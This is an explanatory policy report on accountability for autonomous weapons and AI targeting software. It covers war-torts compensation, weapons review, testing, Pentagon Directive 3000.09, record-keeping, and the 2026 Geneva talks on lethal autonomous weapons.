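Under Crootof's plan, the family would receive compensation in all three versions of the valley case, including the one with the unforeseeable fault. Criminal trials would continue separately, but they are a poor source of compensation because, as Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* notes, war criminals seldom have the money. After the ICC convicted Ahmad al-Mahdi of destroying shrines in Timbuktu, the court's largely donor-funded trust fund had to cover the damages.

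Donilon and colleagues propose a national alternative, a compensation plan for any civilian harmed by American operations. It would resemble the coverage for civilian contractors, whom US law has required employers or the government to compensate for death and injury from the hazards of war for about 80 years. Creating the plan would require an act of Congress, not an international agreement.

### Cost and deterrence

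The most obvious objection is cost. Donilon and colleagues write that more than 400,000 civilians died as a direct result of the wars the United States and its allies fought after the September 2001 attacks. Paying $150,000 for each death would have cost $60 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $8 trillion that researchers at Brown University estimate those wars cost the United States. The total would be lower if the United States paid only for deaths its own side caused, since insurgents killed many of these civilians, and higher if it also paid for injuries and destroyed homes.

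Poorer states have more to fear from liability for compensation. *Whose war is it anyway?* (2024), an article about wars of aggression, warns that heavy reparations can amount to collective punishment of the paying population, and proposes taking the state's capacity to pay into account. In 2022, the ICJ considered whether Uganda could afford the payments when it ordered the country to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million, in five annual instalments, for an occupation and its effects. A war torts scheme could also consider a state's capacity to pay.

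A second objection is that payments would not change how armies behave. Airwars counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days of the Iran war, some of them presumably caused by Israel. If the United States had paid $150,000 for each of these deaths, the total would have been about $255 million. That is less than $20,000 for each of the 13,000 American strikes, a small sum when a single missile can cost about $2 million.

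But compensation should be compared with the cost of preventing deaths. Suppose each of the 166 or so civilian-harm posts that the Pentagon once had cost $150,000 a year, or about $25 million in total. Preventing one death in ten would then save enough compensation to cover their cost. An official who wanted to cut the posts would at least have to explain why the saving was worth it. Crootof hopes for this kind of effect, arguing that careless leaders might find financial incentives harder to undo than a policy. The incentive would be stronger if the money came from the military's own budget rather than general taxation.

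Paying for lawful harm would also tie what an army owes to the scale of its campaign. Under a fault-based rule, an army that takes reasonable care owes nothing, whether it launches 30 munitions or 3,000. If it has to pay for every civilian death, each additional launch adds to what it can expect to owe, so it has a reason to consider whether that launch is necessary. It also has a reason to look for flaws that no court would have blamed it for missing.

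The opposite worry is that payments might deter too much, and a government might decline to protect a threatened population because it would have to pay for every mistake. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, expects a rule requiring compensation without fault to disrupt the existing balance of interests in the law of war. At the sums discussed here, though, compensation would seldom decide whether a rich state intervened, and a fund shared among allies could help poorer states.

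### Moral hazard and political feasibility

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost or when one has already paid for them. A commander might come to think of civilian deaths as something the budget covers. Day-care centres in Haifa provide some evidence for this effect. When they began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as a service they could buy. Keeping criminal and disciplinary penalties alongside the payments should reduce the danger, since compensation would not excuse a commander from punishment for an unlawful strike.

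The defending side might also place more civilians near its bases to increase the compensation the attacker owes. But its leaders would gain little directly if the money goes to families, and a side willing to use civilians as shields already has stronger military reasons to do so. Article 39 already partly addresses this problem by taking the injured state's own negligence into account when setting reparation. The United States could use it to argue that Iran should not have kept a school beside an active missile base. That argument might justify making Iran pay a share of the compensation, but not reducing what the children's parents receive.

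A greater danger is that a state that must pay for every civilian it kills will deny killing them. Armies already decide which reports of civilian deaths to accept, and having to pay for each death would make them more reluctant to accept the reports. An independent body would have to assess the claims, using hospital records, satellite images and wreckage as well as the army's own files. It would need to accept fairly modest proof, because families whose homes were bombed may have lost their documents.

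Political feasibility is the hardest problem. The states that fight most have the least reason to join an international scheme, and armed groups are unlikely to pay at all. Crootof can cite the commissions for Kuwait and Ukraine as evidence that governments can process mass claims, but in both cases most of the governments involved were arranging for someone else to pay. The plan by Donilon and colleagues is more realistic because one country's legislature could adopt it without waiting for rival states. Even so, to help the families in Minab, Congress would have to vote money for citizens of a country the United States had just been bombing.

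Fixed payments could also let a state close a case without explaining it. Germany paid for the strike near Kunduz, and the United States paid for Flight 655, without admitting liability. A parent in Minab may want to know why nobody looked at the playground as much as they want the money. Any compensation law should therefore require the state to pay promptly and, separately, to tell the family what its investigators found. Families who accept the money should keep the right to sue.

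## Assigning responsibility before a system is used

An army cannot tell a bereaved family who decided what unless it assigned roles in advance and recorded the decisions. Its main tools for this are legal review, realistic testing, senior approval, limits on use, named roles, operator training and records. The example of the launcher-hunting munition in the valley shows how each can help or fail.

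### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers first establish what the weapon does and how the army plans to use it. They then check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one does blinding lasers, and whether soldiers could use it without breaking the general rules on distinction and needless suffering. The most useful result is often a list of conditions. For example, a lawyer might approve the valley munition for open ground without traffic but not for farmland.

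Legal review guards against buying a weapon that nobody could lawfully use as planned. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of talks in Geneva on 2 September, Mexico's delegate argued that reviews should identify the necessary conditions of use in advance. A commander who ignores such a condition can't justify doing so by pointing to the lawyers' approval of the weapon.

But a lawyer depends on other people's evidence, and would find the 5,000 clean test passes that included no pipe lorries as reassuring as a commander would. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what conditions a reviewer set. It also binds only parties to the Protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. And a ministry may decide that software which only ranks targets is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, in which case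 no lawyer reviews it.

Updates complicate reviews further, because a review covers one version of a weapon and engineers may change the detector a month later. Delegates in Geneva argued over whether a change should be "significant", "substantial" or "material" before it triggers a new review. Under any of these terms, a new alert threshold could escape review, even though changing that one number in a settings file can more than double the alerts. A better test would be whether the change alters which objects the weapon attacks.

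### Testing in realistic conditions

Testing should catch weapons that work on the range but fail in war. Mexico wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, which is a demanding standard. Suppose the munition might encounter four seasons, three kinds of light, five kinds of terrain and six types of civilian vehicle, with or without jamming, for a total of 720 combinations. For each combination, testers need about 300 passes without an error to be 95% confident that the munition wrongly attacks fewer than 1% of vehicles. Covering all 720 would take 216,000 passes, or nearly six years at 100 a day.

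If the army commits to using the munition only over farmland on summer days, 12 combinations remain and the tests take 36 days. The test result then has to include that limit. A commander who knowingly launches the munition in winter is using it in untested conditions and can't blame the testers.

The commander may receive only one headline figure from a long report, without the conditions attached to it. Enemy crews who learn that the munition ignores pipe lorries also have a reason to disguise launchers as pipe lorries, which would make the old results unreliable.

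### Senior approval under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the version of 25 January 2023, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding.

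Requiring three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon prevents a programme office from introducing it without any of them accepting the risk. If the weapon later attacks farm traffic, investigators can ask the three officials what they knew about its error rate. The approval is worth little, though, if they sign a two-page summary that omits the error rate.

The directive also has gaps. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Decision-support software like Maven doesn't need the review, because a person still selects the target.

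The president can also change the policy without Congress. Donald Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report from China's Xinhua news agency that relays The Washington Post. By late September the government had not published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

### Limits on target type, area and duration

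A commander cannot foresee every encounter, but she can limit the risk by restricting what a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. Cutting the valley search from two hours to one would halve the number of pipe lorries the munition meets and reduce its chance of attacking one from about 18% to about 10%. Searching at night, when the roads are empty, would reduce that chance almost to zero.

Limits also help divide responsibility. If the munition attacks a lorry inside the area and hours she set, investigators should start with her reasons for choosing them. If it flies outside the area, they should start with the developer and whoever tested the navigation.

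A written limit on a weapon's use works only if the software can enforce it. A munition that loses its position because of jamming may not detect that it has left its permitted area. A limit on target type is even less reliable, because "launchers only" depends on the detector that confuses launchers with lorries. Hurried staff can also set limits so wide that they hardly restrict anything, such as allowing attacks on all military vehicles in a province for 30 days.

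### Named roles and training

Naming roles deals with the problem of many hands. Procurement is a good time to start. A briefing by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes procurement as the stage at which buyers specify how people will interact with the machine. An army could fill in a table like this one for the valley munition.

| Decision | Person who answers for it | Power that person needs |
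|---|---|---|
| The site information is current | Head of the intelligence cell | Take a site off the target list |
| This software version is fit for farmland | Programme manager | Withdraw an update |
| Area, hours and target types | Commander | Postpone or cancel the launch |
| Release of each munition | Operator | Refuse without a penalty |
| Watching for new faults | Safety officer outside the unit | Ground every munition of the type |

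The power in the last column matters as much as the name, because an officer who answers for the software but can't withdraw an update would take the blame for a faulty one without being able to stop its use. Names also go out of date, as they did when responsibility for Maven moved between offices during the Iran war, so each handover needs a date and a signature.

Definitions can also leave someone out. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, quotes Directive 3000.09's definition of an operator as a person "who operates a platform or weapon system". An analyst who approves people or buildings as targets on a screen may operate neither, even though the analyst may do more to decide who dies than the crew that releases the bomb.

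Training addresses automation bias and mistaken ideas about what the software checks. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, a mistake an instructor could easily have corrected. To test whether training works, an army could adapt a method from airport security. Screeners' X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a fictional weapon to the scan of a real bag, and supervisors see who notices. An army could plant false launchers in exercises and measure how many each operator rejects.

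Training courses fail when they teach operators how to use a system's menus but not what errors it makes, or when a system update makes last year's lessons wrong. Commanders can also use the training as an excuse, even though it doesn't help an operator who has three seconds for each decision.

### The Iraq strikes of February 2024

On 2 February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack in Jordan killed three American soldiers. Iraq's government said 16 people died on its territory, including civilians. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. Central Command later said it did not know whether AI had been involved.

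The two statements may be consistent. Moore could have known that analysts were using the software that week, even if nobody had recorded which targets came from it. An analyst might copy a detected building's coordinates into a target file without noting how the building was found, and it would then look like any other target.

Without that line, a family in Iraq can't ask most of the questions in the preceding sections, such as what the detector had learned, what threshold it used or whether the reviewer looked at anything else, because nobody can tell them whether a detector played any part. The omission also harms the army. If the software mistook a farm shed for a rocket store, it may repeat the mistake, and engineers can't trace the fault without knowing which strikes to examine.

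Missing records also undermine the main argument for these systems, that they reduce mistakes, because a force that can't identify which strikes used the software has no good evidence for or against that claim.

A useful record would include:

- the software version and threshold in use
- the image or other data behind the proposal, with its date
- what the screen showed, including scores and warnings
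- who approved or rejected the proposal, when, and after how long
- which independent source that person checked

The record should include rejected proposals because an approval rate means little without them. With such records, an inspector can review approvals without waiting for a disaster. If the inspector draws 300 approvals at random from 13,000 strikes and finds no inadequate checks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the checks were inadequate.

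Records can fail even if nobody deletes them. A box marked "AI used: yes" shows almost nothing, and operators in a hurry will type the same reason every time. A drone without a data link may destroy its own log when it explodes. Secrecy is the hardest problem, because the army that made the mistake usually holds the evidence. Automatically sending a copy of the records to an inspector outside the chain of command would protect them from the people they might embarrass, without revealing them to the enemy.

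### What states agreed in September 2026

Some of these measures appear in a text that governments agreed in Geneva, where they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocols of this 1980 treaty restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

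On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, containing "a set of elements of an instrument". The elements are not a treaty and create no new legal duties. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the next day, presumably because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock on Friday evening to let delegates finish.

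#### The characterization

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the final paragraph 25. Under that paragraph, any set of weapons and other components "operating together" is a lethal autonomous weapon system if it is "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

In a United Nations transcript from that Friday, the chair recorded the group's understanding that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do, not on what its designer intended. A weapon counts as autonomous if officers give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. The position is different if the officers have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

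The valley munition is clearly covered, because it may attack any launcher it finds. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case. If its operators had picked out the propane tanks at one petrol station, Russia could argue that they chose a specific group of targets, so the drone falls outside the text. Officials and journalists have treated that strike as a landmark in autonomous killing, so it would be odd if the first agreed characterization did not cover it.

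Sari's main concern is networks. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which he takes to mean that the weapon needed them to operate. A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so the station was not part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one drone may find a target today and another tomorrow, so it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance. Read literally, the text could cover any component *capable* of contributing, and lawyers might then have to review each one under Article 36. The chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

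His reading could help assign responsibility, because Maven-like software that can also run without an operator's approval might count as part of an autonomous weapon. Someone would then have to review it before the approval step was switched off. But the reading could also cover every radar and weather station an army owns, which would be too many to review. States would need to agree on a narrower test, such as whether a component's error could change which object the weapon attacks.

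#### From the December draft to the final text

In the phrase "human judgement and control", judgement means that a person assesses whether an attack would be lawful, and control means that people can limit the weapon's effects and stop it. Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, states should ensure both through a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, a way to deactivate the weapon, and a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission. The chair described the final version at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His account, delegates' statements and press reports show what changed.

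| Subject | December 2025 draft | By adoption in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes up one system | "Functionally integrated" weapons and components | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that its capabilities and limitations "are understood" | Its use and expected effects must be capable of being understood |
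| Chain of command | Weapons operate under a responsible chain of command | Principle kept |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Restriction gone by July |
| Making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to machines | Principle kept |

Some of these changes look small, such as the placement of the word "human". In a statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word to both judgement and control. The final word order attaches it only to judgement, which leaves room to argue that software can exercise some of the control.

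The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" matters more for blame. Under the December wording, a state should make sure that the people in charge understand the weapon, while under the later wording it may be enough that they could have understood it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explained that it is difficult to ensure actual understanding. That is true, but an army can at least test its operators, as it tests its pilots.

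The largest cuts came at the end. American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the final 15 hours, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). They removed a requirement that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, which had been added between the December draft and July. They also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to the closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

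The last of those deletions is defensible. If a person had to review every individual target before a strike, no weapon could lawfully operate as paragraph 25 describes. The rule would amount to a ban, so states that wanted to regulate these weapons had grounds to object. Removing the predictability requirement is much harder to defend. A commander can't judge whether an attack will be lawful if she can't predict roughly what the weapon will do, and the July draft required only that its functions be "adequately" predictable and reliable.

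The December draft kept the principle of responsibility when other text was cut. States had accepted in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and the draft applied this to states, parties to a conflict and individuals throughout a weapon's life. The principle rules out the excuse that the machine decided, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible. The phrase "responsible chain of command" has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify who sets the threshold, who checks the data or who may refuse.

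The text also places no duties on companies, although engineers make many of the choices that determine what a weapon attacks. Türkiye went further and stated for the record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. The text does not regulate decision support as such either, so an army could follow every paragraph and still let analysts approve a list of names after spending 20 seconds on each.

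### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, would start negotiations based on the September text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that over 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier. Halfway through the conference, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

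Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a compromise of 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft within 2027.

The conference accepted the later date but did not agree to negotiations. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*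 (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called this an "empty agreement". That may be too harsh, because lawyers will spend two years on wording that could become a protocol, and an instrument would at least be more definite than another discussion. But one state can block the wording, the recommendation or the final adoption, and at the September talks two delegations removed a lot of wording in one night.

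Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia says discussing the weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. A separate treaty would probably be stronger but lack the states most likely to build the weapons. Its members could also withdraw later. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

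### Existing law or new prohibitions

The United States and Russia both consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons, that autonomy could reduce the harm they do, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye does not want "control" to mean constant direct control over a weapon at every phase. On 3 September, the American delegate asked that the text state existing law accurately and clearly mark anything that goes beyond it.

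On this view, a clear chain of command is most of what is needed to assign responsibility. Commanders' duties under targeting law already apply whatever the technology. If someone is responsible for each decision, a new treaty adds little, and a broad ban might rule out a weapon that would have spared civilians. An army can also apply this approach now, to decision support as well as to autonomous weapons, without waiting for 128 governments to agree.

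The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes two further rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that use people as their target profile. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The second rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus carrying soldiers may carry schoolchildren later the same day.

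Other supporters worry about delay and inconsistency. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would solve nothing, and that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that Secretary-General António Guterres has called these weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018. In 2023 he asked for a treaty by 2026, a deadline states have effectively missed.

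The Red Cross's rules would make responsibility easier to assign because the breach would occur at the launch rather than the strike, an advantage their opponents tend to overlook. Under existing law, a claimant must usually show that the attacker failed to do something feasible, using evidence that the attacker holds. Under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a commander would break the rule by launching one, whatever she expected it to do. If the weapon's computer were still readable after the strike, it might be enough to prove what the weapon was set to target.

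A ban on targeting people would have covered the ten drones near Chasiv Yar, which reportedly attacked whatever they found, including soldiers, even though the known deaths were probably lawful. Some will see that as a drawback, since there may have been no civilians nearby. If the drone used against the Zaporizhzhia petrol station counted as autonomous, the limit to military objects would have forbidden the attack even if army vehicles refuelled there. Neither rule would have protected the school in Minab, because people chose that building as a target.

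The two positions address partly different problems. New prohibitions are the better answer to weapons that choose among people, or among objects whose status can change, because no commander can reliably make that judgement hours ahead. The ICRC still supports the stronger of its two rules. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for states to return to a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

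Named roles, working checks and good records matter more for decision support than anything under discussion in Geneva, and any defence ministry could adopt them now. But a ministry can drop them just as easily. The Pentagon built up its civilian-harm staff after 2022 and cut most of the posts within three years, and one presidential memorandum was enough to reopen Directive 3000.09. Writing the main requirements into national law, including a duty to record when software proposed a target, would make them harder to abandon in the weeks before a war.
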